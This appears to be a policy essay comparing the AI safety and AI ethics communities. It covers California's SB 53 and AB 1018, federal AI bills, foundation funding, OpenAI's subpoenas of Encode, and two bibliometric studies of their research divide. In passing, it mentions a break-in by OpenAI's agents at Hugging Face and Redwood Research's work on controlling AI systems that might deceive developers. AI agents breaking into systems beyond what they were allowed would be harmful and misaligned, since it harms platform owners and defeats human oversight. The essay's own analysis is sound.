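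AB 1018, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would regulate software that helps make decisions about people. Developers would have to test their systems for discriminatory results. People would be told when software had played a part in a decision about them, and could correct wrong information or appeal. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* quotes a letter from the bill's sponsors, SEIU California and TechEquity Action, that cited lending models twice as likely to reject Black applicants as White applicants with the same finances. EPIC's *Strong Bill Protecting Consumers from Harms of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) likened the bill to Colorado's AI Act, so AB 1018 is a fair test of whether safety groups would work for a law of that kind.

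The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025) lists 57 supporters as of 8 September. They include nine unions or union bodies, Asian Americans Advancing Justice Southern California, Equal Rights Advocates, and the Bay Area's Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights. Seven of the 57 also backed SB 53, counting the Tech Oversight Project and Tech Oversight California as one organisation.

| Organisation | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 | AB 1018, September 2025 |
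|---|---|---|---|
| **AI ethics** | | | |
| AI Now, Algorithmic Justice League, DAIR, Data & Society | – | – | – |
| **AI safety, or partly so** | | | |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Co-sponsor | – | – |
| Encode | Co-sponsor | Co-sponsor | – |
| Future of Life Institute | – | Supporter | – |
| Redwood Research | Supporter | Supporter | – |
| Secure AI Project | – | Co-sponsor | – |
| **Others** | | | |
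| California Federation of Labor Unions | – | Supporter | Supporter |
| Common Sense Media | – | Supporter | Supporter |
| Economic Security Project and its California group | Co-sponsor | Co-sponsor | Supporter |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | If amended | – | – |
| EPIC | – | – | Supporter |
| Oakland Privacy | If amended | Supporter | Supporter |
| Public Citizen | – | – | Supporter |
| SEIU California | Supporter | Supporter | Co-sponsor |
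| TechEquity | – | Supporter | Co-sponsor |
| Tech Oversight | – | Supporter | Supporter |

Support was mostly one-sided. Both sponsors of AB 1018, the discrimination bill, supported SB 53, the safety bill. Of SB 53's three sponsors, only Economic Security California Action supported AB 1018, and it belongs to neither community. The other two were Encode and the Secure AI Project. Encode's lack of support is more surprising, since algorithmic bias was one of its causes when it was a youth movement.

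Safety groups had stayed away from AB 1018 even before a late amendment made it less relevant to people who study frontier models. Bauer-Kahan exempted generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, on 5 September, but the July list already had the same 57 names. The safety groups may have had too few staff to work on two bills at once, though filing a letter would have taken little effort.

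The four leading ethics groups were not on AB 1018's list either, although the bill was about their own subject, so their absence from SB 53's list is little evidence of their view of AI safety. National research institutes may leave state bills to local partners. However, the Future of Life Institute is also national, and it filed in favour of SB 53 but not AB 1018.

Lawmakers supported the other side's bills more readily than the safety groups did. Wiener voted for AB 1018 in the Senate Judiciary Committee on 15 July 2025. Bauer-Kahan chaired the Assembly committee that passed SB 53 by ten votes to none.

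Both bills had also called for independent audits. On 15 July the Senate committee recorded that Bauer-Kahan would delay AB 1018's audits of developers until 2030 to let a market for auditors develop. The next day *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for a July hearing, proposed adding annual audits to SB 53, also from 2030 and for the same reason. Stix and Maas had used mandatory audits as their example of a measure that both communities could support for different reasons. The two coalitions could have campaigned together for one auditing profession that would check for both discrimination and loss of control, but they seem to have fought for their audits separately. Wiener dropped the audits from SB 53 in September 2025, and AB 1018 no longer included them by August 2026.

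Another bill that year, SB 7, would have stopped employers from relying mainly on software to discipline or fire workers. The state labour federation sponsored it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 7 (McNerney)* describes its supporters as labour organisations and advocacy groups, such as the California Nurses Association and an immigrant rights coalition. The bill passed the Assembly 45 to 17 and the Senate 28 to 9, according to the Office of Sen. McNerney, but Newsom vetoed it.

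### Did safety groups accept a trade?

Newsom signed SB 53 in the same session. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois enacted its own frontier AI law in July 2026. Over the same period, Colorado replaced its law against algorithmic discrimination with a weaker one, and California's AB 1018 failed. To a civil rights lawyer, it could look as if safety advocates had got their laws by leaving discrimination out.

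Lawmakers weakened frontier bills as well, so the contrast is less clear. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed had fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The law that takes effect in January 2027 sets that maximum at $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois has laws of both kinds, since it had banned discriminatory AI in employment in 2024.

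The opposition to each bill explains the difference in outcomes better than a trade does. Nine organisations, mostly technology and business associations, opposed SB 53 or demanded changes to it. AB 1018 had more than 80 listed opponents, including banks, insurers, hospitals, dentists, Los Angeles County and the body that runs California's courts. SB 53 applied to a handful of AI companies, while AB 1018 applied to almost any large institution that makes decisions about people. The University of California supported SB 53 and opposed AB 1018.

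Public bodies also said that AB 1018 would be expensive. The university's health system expected to pay $42 million to start complying and about $24 million in continuing costs. The State Water Board feared that the definition of an automated decision system might include its spreadsheets. The courts thought they could lose the tools they use to assess defendants before trial. Total costs might reach hundreds of millions of dollars a year. But the state's technology department had reported in May that no state agency used a high-risk automated system, as CalMatters pointed out. The prison department also said that it used no automated decision systems, but it listed several tools that the bill might cover. One was COMPAS, which predicts whether people will reoffend and is among the most studied examples in algorithmic fairness research.

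On 12 September Bauer-Kahan put the bill on hold until 2026. Her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) calls this a pause and quotes Samantha Gordon of TechEquity on the "massive industry opposition". When the bill returned in August 2026, it no longer required audits or detailed impact assessments, and many of employers' duties applied only when a decision went against someone. The Orange County Business Council's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) acknowledges the "meaningful improvements" but still opposes the bill. The bill missed the Senate's deadline, as the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* records, and died.

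A letter from Encode would probably not have changed that. A bargain would also have required safety groups to offer something, such as their silence on discrimination, to someone who could give them a frontier law in return. The Californian analyses contain no sign of such an offer. The two bills had different authors and mostly different opponents, and both could have passed. Safety groups seem to have been indifferent to AB 1018. Their indifference left the bill's supporters with less help, but it was not a deal at their expense.

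Colorado is harder to judge. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation signed Demand Progress's May 2025 letter against the moratorium, which would have blocked Colorado's law among others. They were defending a state's right to pass such laws, which a group can do without caring much for Colorado's. It is unclear whether any safety group lobbied in Denver in 2026 to keep the original act. Such lobbying would be a better test than the letters, because by then Colorado's legislators were rewriting the act's duties and no frontier AI law was at stake.

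### The federal bills of 2026

Congress has no equivalent of California's supporter lists. Members cosponsor each other's bills, but outside groups announce their endorsements in press releases, often the sponsor's. Federal lobbying reports list the bills a group worked on but not whether it supported or opposed them. Because no official document shows which safety or civil rights groups supported each of the main AI bills of 2026, the bills' contents are a better guide to whose priorities they served.

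Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three bills. The FRONTIER Act, as Lori Trahan revised it, would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. All three would let the government block dangerous models. Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

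The main powers in all four bills depend on what a model can do, and would give little help to a job applicant whom ordinary hiring software had unfairly rejected. The liability clause in the SAFE AI Act comes closest to helping, since someone harmed by an advanced model might use it, but it is a rule about accidents, not a civil rights provision. AB 1018, by contrast, would have required tests for unequal results before anyone was harmed.

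None of the three regulatory bills would override stronger state laws, however, so a safety group could endorse any of them without giving up a future version of AB 1018. Trahan's revised bill lacks binding standards, so it meets only part of what safety groups requested in their September 2026 letter to Senate leaders. That letter is not an endorsement of any bill.

Public Citizen and Consumer Reports took the ethics community's side in California in 2025, backing AB 1018 but not SB 53. A year later, both signed the letter about catastrophic risk. No safety group made a comparable move toward the ethics community, at least in California, where AB 1018 came back in a milder form and failed again.

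### Allies on the right and the left

In Washington, safety groups put much of their effort into winning over conservatives, because Republicans controlled Congress and the White House and the moratorium vote had shown that some of them would defy the technology industry. An evangelical pastor might persuade a Republican senator whom AI Now could not.

Woolf spoke to staff at three safety groups in the autumn of 2025 about the revolt on the right. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation praised Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, as one of the first lawmakers to reject the moratorium outright. Brendan Steinhauser, the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, attributed evangelical opposition to AI to the belief that God made people in his own image and that nothing should supersede them. That belief gives people a reason to oppose superintelligence even if they have never heard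 of longtermism, but no particular reason to worry about biased mortgage software.

Steinhauser's colleague Peyton Hornberger divided the movement's concerns into "acute harms" and long-term or existential risks. Her examples of acute harms were children's safety online and chatbots that exploit people or worsen a mental health crisis. MacKenzie's example of what Congress could achieve was the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law against sexual deepfakes made without consent. These groups therefore cared about serious present harms as well as distant risks, but the present harms they chose were ones conservatives already cared about, and discrimination was not among them. The interviews were for an article about the populist right, which may have influenced their choice of examples, but the children's and parents' groups on SB 53's list suggest the same preference.

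Elections made allies more valuable. On 26 August 2025, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and others pledged $200 million to two new super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns. They planned to use the money against politicians sceptical of AI. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another safety group, told Woolf the pledges were a sign that AI was "starting to become a campaign trail issue". Candidates who favoured regulation would need voters willing to support them for it.

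NBC News reported that the Center for AI Safety incubated Humans First, a campaign group that addresses the populist right. In 2024 the center's political arm had worked for SB 1047 alongside Encode and an economic-justice group. Through Humans First, the center was helping to build a constituency that its progressive allies could not reach. The choice made sense while Republicans were in power, and it may not have driven away any of those allies. But it gave the center a reason to avoid subjects that divide left and right, and discrimination was one of the most divisive after Trump's order against "woke AI".

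Progressive organisers lead the Guardrails Alliance. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Guardrails Action, apparently the alliance's campaigning arm, sent candidates a letter warning that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulations. The letter does not prove that progressives had adopted the safety community's whole outlook, because "safety" in an election campaign can mean protecting teenagers from chatbots as well as preventing catastrophes. Still, they were threatening to use their political influence to win safety rules. SEIU and TechEquity had done something similar in Sacramento a year earlier, when they supported SB 53 while their own bill was in trouble.

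## Grants and funders

Most of the groups that lobbied in Sacramento and Washington depend on donations, so their funders help decide which of them have the staff to work on another community's bill. In October 2025, ten foundations, including long-standing backers of ethics research, pooled money for AI work. None of their first joint grants went to the leading safety groups. Meanwhile, the largest safety funder was on course to increase its spending about sixfold in two years, and it announced no funding for work on discrimination.

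### Humanity AI

Ten foundations promised $500 million over five years to a programme called Humanity AI. In its launch statement, the MacArthur Foundation listed itself, Ford, Omidyar Network, Mozilla, Mellon, Packard, Kapor, Lumina, Doris Duke and the Siegel Family Endowment as partners. They would pay for work on democracy, education, culture, labour and security.

A safety group reading that list would probably look first at security. The statement mentions that people worry about AI's risks to national security, but its examples of what the foundations wanted to fix were driverless cars and automated decisions about credit and lending. Unfair lending software is a standard subject of fairness research. The foundations' use of "security" therefore still covered bias, although the British government had adopted the same word as it dropped bias from its AI institute's work.

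According to Granted AI, a commercial site for grant applicants, each of the ten foundations behind the $500 million directs money through its own application process, as MacArthur did with an initial $10 million. A smaller pooled fund makes grants on behalf of all ten. Some of the $500 million may therefore be money that the foundations would have spent on similar work anyway.

The pooled fund made its first grants in May 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $8 million for 12 organisations, with another $10 million to follow through an open competition. AI Now received $500,000 for policy research on AI's effects on labour, climate and government. DAIR, which started with $3.7 million, received the same amount as AI Now to connect researchers who work with local communities. Data & Society leads the largest project, a $3 million programme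 called AI Civics on how communities can influence where and how people use AI. It will begin with meetings in public libraries, arranged with the Digital Public Library of America.

Three of the four leading ethics groups thus received money, and the Algorithmic Justice League did not. The Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode are not on the list either. A few recipients do not clearly belong to either community. TechEquity, which received $500,000, had co-sponsored California's discrimination bill and supported the state's frontier AI bill, but the foundations funded it to hold the technology industry accountable for spreading prosperity, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. Partnership on AI brings academics, companies and campaigners together, and the Council on Foreign Relations studies the foreign policy questions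 that AI raises.

The open competition, announced on 10 September 2026, was narrower. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) limited it to education, labour and culture, which left out democracy and security, the two areas where a safety group would have fitted most easily. Grants ranged from $75,000 to $1 million. The foundations excluded research-only projects but invited evaluations of AI systems and audits of whether they work as intended. A safety laboratory experienced in testing models could have joined a teachers' union to test a tutoring program, provided the teachers set the goals. The call also gave priority to projects using models that anyone can download. Some safety researchers consider it dangerous to release very capable models this way, because the developer can't take them back.

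Neither launch document presents the money as a response to the backlash or as a replacement for lost federal research grants. MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, said the stakes were too high to leave decisions "to a handful of companies and leaders within them". Ford cited a survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI. Beth Goldberg, the programme's director, said in the announcement by Humanity AI (2026) that she wanted a better future "with AI or without it". The attacks from Washington may have helped the ten foundations' boards to agree, but public unease about AI would have been a sufficient reason.

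### Coefficient Giving and the safety donors

In 2024, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field. It committed $351 million in 2025. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Other safety donors are much smaller. Longview Philanthropy directed about $60 million in 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, gave about $35 million.

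These sums have reversed a comparison that was common when Humanity AI began. In *Closing the Gap*, the blogger bradleclerc wrote that the programme's $500 million was about four times Open Philanthropy's annual spending on AI safety. That compared five years of Humanity AI's money with one year of Open Philanthropy's, and it used figures that are now far too low. Humanity AI's pledge is $100 million a year, and Coefficient expected to commit ten times that in 2026.

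| Money | When | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity AI, whole pledge | Five years from October 2025 | $500 million | Democracy, education, culture, labour, security |
| Humanity AI, first pooled grants | May 2026 | $8 million | Twelve organisations, including three leading ethics groups |
| Humanity AI, open competition | September 2026 | $10 million | Community-led work on education, labour and culture |
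| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | 2024 | $168 million | Technical safety, security, building the field |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | 2025 | $351 million | The same |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | 2026, expected | Over $1 billion | The same |
| Coefficient Giving, health and economic effects of AI | 2026 | $10–30 million | Research, institutions, policy and services |
| OpenAI Foundation, first grants | December 2025 | $40.5 million | More than 200 nonprofits, without restrictions |

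Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. That is twenty times Humanity AI's entire first round. Coefficient's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep control of AI systems that might deceive their developers. Redwood's chief scientist had helped investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Another $68 million over three years was for Epoch AI, which measures AI progress. Part of this money buys computing power, which a policy institute like AI Now needs much less of, so the gap in funding is larger than the gap in what each community can do, though not twenty times larger.

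Coefficient's account of its spending mentions no grant for fairness, discrimination or civil rights. This suggests that it made none but doesn't prove it, because the foundation was advertising its biggest safety and biosecurity grants and might have left out a small one on another subject. The foundation gives to many causes, and Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reported more than $1 billion in total giving for 2025, about a third of it for AI safety.

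The foundation came closest to the ethics community's concerns with a call for projects on health and economic outcomes in a world that AI might reshape. fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026) lists the call's budget as $10 million to $30 million, with single grants of up to $10 million. A study of how poor households cope when AI takes over their work might qualify. That subject would be familiar to ethics researchers, but the call doesn't mention unequal treatment.

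Coefficient gave two main reasons for spending faster. It thought AI able to transform society might arrive within a few years, and it expected other large donors to enter the field, which would then need organisations ready to use their money. It did not mention government hostility.

Grants usually follow events by a year or more, so they are poor evidence about a backlash that began in January 2025. Humanity AI announced its programme nine months later, made its first joint grants seven months after that, and accepted applications to its open competition until 21 October 2026. Any shift in its priorities after the attacks might only now be reaching recipients. This delay explains less about Coefficient, which approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's planned institute, which will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation. Coefficient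 had time to defend fairness researchers after the order against "woke AI" if it had wanted to.

### Who would pay for work on both?

In *Closing the Gap*, bradleclerc argues that nobody would fund a researcher who wanted to use interpretability, a safety speciality, to find out how a language model represents race and whether that makes it rank job applicants unfairly. The proposal would not match any of the 21 research directions in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, and an ethics funder's staff would struggle to judge the mathematics. The researcher would have to play down either the interpretability or the focus on discrimination, depending on the funder.

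He adds that funders reward each side for criticising the other. When an ethics researcher calls extinction a distraction, she is also telling progressive foundations why they should fund her work. A safety researcher who calls ethics work vague is showing his donors the technical rigour they like. Both researchers can be sincere, since donors can simply choose applicants whose arguments they already find convincing.

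The incentive is real, but the essay describes an imagined proposal, not one that a funder rejected. Humanity AI's open competition is also a partial exception, because the foundations could have funded a worker-led audit of hiring software as a labour project, though not a purely scientific study of the model's internals. The researcher would first have had to find a union, which is a different and perhaps better obstacle than the one bradleclerc describes.

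Some donors could in principle support both communities. Omidyar Network and Mozilla are partners in Humanity AI, but none of its joint grants has gone to a safety group. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, spent about $10 million on AI safety research in 2025. Most of its other AI funding supports the use of AI in science, so it is a general science funder with a safety programme.

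OpenAI's foundation has the money to change this. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) reported that it had awarded $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to more than 200 nonprofits and had committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", meaning ways to reduce AI's risks. Groups from either community could apply, but they would be taking money tied to a company that both communities want the government to regulate.

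In a joint programme, the partners choose a question together, divide the work and share responsibility for the result. Even a shared donor would not be enough to create one. Data & Society and the library network have something like this in AI Civics, but neither Humanity AI nor Coefficient announced anything similar between an ethics institute and a safety group.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

Krietzberg (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* that OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August 2025, one addressed to Encode and the other to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to become a more conventional company, and Encode had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments. Encode was also campaigning for SB 53, California's frontier AI bill, which the legislature had not yet passed.

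OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, later published the nine requests, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #15*. Several concerned Musk. Another covered documents showing every donor to Encode, with amounts and dates, and one covered all documents about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI", whether or not Musk was involved. Two concerned contacts with the Future of Life Institute, which OpenAI listed beside Meta and Mark Zuckerberg.

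Kwon called the subpoenas routine. He said that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, that lawyers normally start with broad requests and then narrow them, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. The Decoder quotes one of the company's lawyers, Ann O'Leary, as telling the San Francisco Standard that its critics kept dodging the question of "who is really funding them". OpenAI had some grounds for asking about Musk, whose foundation had once been a major donor to the Future of Life Institute. But Calvin said that Musk had not funded Encode or ever spoken to it, and the request about SB 53 reached well beyond Musk. Mowshowitz is hostile to OpenAI, but the company's own wording shows how broad that request was.

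Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a small watchdog, received a similar demand. He said OpenAI in effect wanted a list of every journalist, congressional office and partner organisation he had talked to about its restructuring. He also said neither he nor his group had taken part in the lawsuit, and Kwon replied that they had campaigned for the same outcome as Musk.

That demand could have made coalitions harder to maintain. Encode had three full-time staff, and Calvin called it the most stressful period of his career. He objected and did not hand over his private messages. A civil rights group might reasonably have wondered whether its own emails to Encode would reach OpenAI's lawyers.

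There is little sign that such fears drove anyone away. AI Now, DAIR and Data & Society joined Encode in signing Demand Progress's letter on state laws on 19 November, about five weeks after Calvin told his story publicly. Signing a list of 250 names is safer than sharing an office or a grant, so somebody may still have declined a closer partnership.

OpenAI's subpoenas also did not create much of an alliance. Calvin's defenders included the researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Mowshowitz calls "no friend to AI safety advocates", but Howard was speaking for himself. Johnston had already worked with other civil society groups to organise an open letter about OpenAI's restructuring, and OpenAI asked Encode about a letter on the same subject, so in that case the cooperation predated the legal demands. The demands are also only loosely part of the backlash, because they came from a company defending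 itself in court and not from the government.

### Accusations about donors

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In November he accused effective altruist billionaires of spending $1 billion to turn Americans against AI. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces the figure to the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk and found that a small group of donors supplied much of their money.

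The accusation is partly true. A few donors dominate safety funding, as critics inside the field had complained before Sacks did, and Anthropic supported SB 53. But the accusation fails to explain state regulation, because many of the bills did not have AI safety donors behind them. No safety group had backed California's discrimination bill, for example. It also explains public opinion poorly. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Eva Roytburg that people mostly worry about the risks of cheating, bias and lost jobs, "not the ones the billionaires talk about".

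Timnit Gebru had attacked the same donors three years earlier, but for helping to build dangerous AI, whereas Sacks attacked them for trying to stop it. An ethics institute could hardly defend those donors against Sacks without softening its own criticism of them. It also had no financial reason to defend them, since it depended on other foundations.

By September 2026 such attacks had become frequent. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, claimed that Anthropic's allies backed groups that publish warnings about AI. Four days later, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared safety researchers to the "censorship industry", its term for people who had fought disinformation on social media, and accused some of them of having moved over from that field. It combined the complaints about safety and censorship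 that Vance had kept separate in Paris. According to Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, critics replied that the administration was using effective altruism to distract from the public's growing concern about AI.

After a year of these accusations, some groups were still willing to work with safety groups. Several consumer and good-government groups signed the September letter to Senate leaders alongside the Future of Life Institute, the day before Crozier's article appeared. The ethics institutes did not sign, but they had also not signed the safety groups' letters in 2024, when the White House was not asking about donors.

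## Studies of the research literature

Joint research would be stronger evidence of cooperation than a shared letter or donor, but two large studies found little of it between the two communities. Roytburg and Miller mapped who had written papers with whom. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined how papers in each field treated the other. The divide is real, although some of the studies' figures overstate its depth. Neither study can show how the backlash affected the divide, because both collections of papers end in 2025.

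### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers that 12 conferences published between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning in general and five cover language processing. The others are FAccT and AIES, the ethics community's main venues, and SaTML, which covers secure and trustworthy machine learning. They selected papers that used at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to discard papers whose main subject belonged to neither field. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

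They sorted these papers by counting keywords. A paper's score is the number of safety terms it uses divided by its total number of safety and ethics terms, so a paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scores 0.75. They classed the 2,874 papers that scored 1 as pure safety, the 2,959 that scored 0 as pure ethics, and the 609 in between as mixed. They scored each author the same way, using all the papers that author had written.

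A co-authorship network links any two people who have written a paper together. Homophily is the share of links that join members of the same group. Suppose four safety researchers and four ethics researchers have ten links: four among the safety researchers, four among the ethics researchers and two between the groups. Eight of the ten links stay within a group, so overall homophily is 80%. The safety researchers have six links, four of them with each other, so their homophily is 67%. The overall figure is higher because it counts each cross-group link once, whereas the separate figures for the two groups each include that link.

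In the network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links were between researchers in the same field. The share was 73.5% among links involving at least one safety researcher and 68.2% among those involving at least one ethics researcher. If people had chosen their co-authors without regard to field, only about half of all links would have been within a field.

The method itself produces some of this separation. When two people write a paper together about jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), the paper links them and also makes both more likely to be labelled as safety researchers, so their labels match partly because they worked together. It would be fairer to label each person using only papers written without the other.

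The labels also hide people who work in both fields. Of the 4,564 authors, 2,328 (51%) had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as links between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", which can't be right. By their definition, a pure safety author has written only pure safety papers and a pure ethics author only pure ethics papers, so two such people can never have written anything together. Cross-field links can exist only if some mixed authors received one label or the other. The percentages support this, because figures of 73.5% and 68.2% for the two communities give exactly 83.1% overall in a network with only two labels. The network therefore shows a milder division than they describe, in which people lean towards one field and mostly write with others who lean the same way.

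Roytburg and Miller use rough keyword lists to judge whether a researcher leans towards ethics or safety. "AI governance" and "AI regulation" are ethics terms, so a safety researcher who writes about regulating frontier models is counted as closer to ethics. "Testing" and "validation" are safety terms, though nearly every machine learning paper involves both. When they tried the lists on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the false-positive rate was 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. Gemini did better, matching each of two human checkers on more than 90% of 120 decisions. But Roytburg and Miller used Gemini only to choose which papers to keep, then sorted those papers by keyword. The loose keywords probably cause some specialists to be counted as mixed authors, which would make the fields look closer than they are.

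The choice of conferences probably has the opposite effect. FAccT and AIES supplied 1,349 of the papers, and the language-processing conferences supplied 2,156. A lawyer who studies hiring software and publishes at FAccT is unlikely to write with a language researcher who studies jailbreaks, whatever either of them thinks of the other's community. Some of the 83.1% therefore reflects the distance between academic disciplines, which can't be distinguished in a network from disagreement between the two communities. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints, where much safety research first appears, and dropped the 78% of authors who had fewer than two papers. That excluded newcomers, who might have been the most willing to start a cross-field collaboration in 2025.

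The divide looks smaller in a network of papers than in a network of people. Roytburg and Miller also built a network that links papers sharing an author, and its homophily was 71.2%. For safety papers the figure was only 46.5%, so more than half of their links led to ethics papers. Evidently, many people who write mostly with their own side have also written a paper classified under the other side's subject.

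### Do a few authors hold the fields together?

Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people, and they call these connections "exceedingly fragile". They examined the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, appeared in 58.0% of these chains, and the top 5% appeared in 88.1%.

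But any network of co-authors has hubs, such as the heads of large laboratories. To account for this, the researchers kept every link and reassigned the safety and ethics labels at random 1,000 times. On average, the top 1% then lay on 52.9% of the paths between the two random groups, and the top 5% lay on 86.4%. The same well-connected people would therefore link almost any two groups picked at random from this network. The real figure for the top 1% is about five percentage points higher, which is unlikely to be chance but is too small to support the claim that safety and ethics are unusually dependent on their go-betweens.

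In another comparison, the researchers randomly reassigned co-authors while keeping each author's number of co-authors the same, and the top 1% then lay on only 38.3% of the paths. Real collaboration runs through hubs much more than random collaboration would, but this result describes the whole network, not the border between the two fields.

Roytburg and Miller found that homophily, the tendency to write with people in one's own community, rose from 83.1% to 90.7% when they removed the 400 best-connected authors. This is better evidence than their finding that removing the 100 best-connected authors reduced the share of paths through the top 1% from 58.0% to zero, because that share also fell to zero in both random comparisons. Prominent researchers seem to write across the divide more than others, so the two communities would be more separate if they stopped.

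They also counted how many pairs of researchers could reach each other within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Up to 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Up to 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9% of cross-field pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with the 21.5% they expected by chance. The real gap is probably smaller. Assigning the field labels at random to the same people would give an expected figure equal to the average over all the pairs in the table, which can't reach 21.5% for groups of the sizes they report. Their baseline probably includes better-connected people.

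The table also shows that two ethics researchers were harder to connect through co-authors than an ethics researcher and a safety researcher, except over the shortest distance. Part of the apparent gap between the communities is therefore due to weak connections within the ethics community. That community appears to consist of many small groups that seldom write together, perhaps because its members come from law, sociology and philosophy as well as computing.

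### Four ways to treat another field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified 3,555 papers to study what researchers write about each other, which a network of who works together does not show. Their 1,775 ethics papers are all the papers from FAccT and AIES since both conferences began in 2018. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they collected 1,780 safety papers from an earlier survey and from 35 laboratories and other organisations, including Anthropic, Redwood Research and Google DeepMind. Unlike Roytburg and Miller, they included preprints.

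They distinguish four ways researchers can treat the other field. In radical confrontation, researchers try to discredit it. In disengagement, they decline to deal with its arguments. In compartmentalised coexistence, they pursue their own agenda and acknowledge the other field only rhetorically, as when a conference puts safety and ethics on separate panels. In critical bridging, they set out where the fields disagree and look in good faith for work they can do together.

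Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted papers into these modes by scoring each one from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's views, and integration measures how far it treats the two fields' concerns as connected. A score of 3 or 4 counts as high. They left out 19 papers whose full text was not online.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
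|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 24 (1.36%) | 48 (2.71%) |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 21 (1.19%) | 38 (2.14%) |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 26 (1.48%) | 6 (0.34%) |

Overall, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged. Of the remaining 163, 72 coexisted with the other field, 59 bridged the two fields and 32 confronted the other field. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront, while safety papers were more likely to coexist or bridge.

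This doesn't mean that safety researchers were more generous. An ethics researcher who thinks talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms has to discuss safety research to make that case, but a safety researcher who thinks discrimination is a low priority can write about something else, and that paper will count as disengaged.

The names of the modes are also harsher than the scores justify. In one paper classed as confrontation, Deborah Raji and colleagues argued that fears of losing control presume a competence that many deployed systems lack, which is a substantive objection and not an attempt to discredit anyone. Most of the papers classed as "disengagement" had no reason to mention the other field, though the label suggests a refusal. One paper in the safety collection, for example, is about how a robot can handle objects without dangerous contact, and a paragraph on biased lending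 would hardly improve it. The 95.4% figure mostly measures how specialised research is. It would be more informative to measure how often papers cross over when their subject concerns both fields, such as whose values a chatbot should follow.

### A language model as judge

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, score the papers. They gave it definitions of the scores and asked it to support each judgement with quotations and a short explanation. They then scored 272 of the papers by hand: the 172 that the model had first placed in the three rare modes, and 100 chosen at random from the disengaged group.

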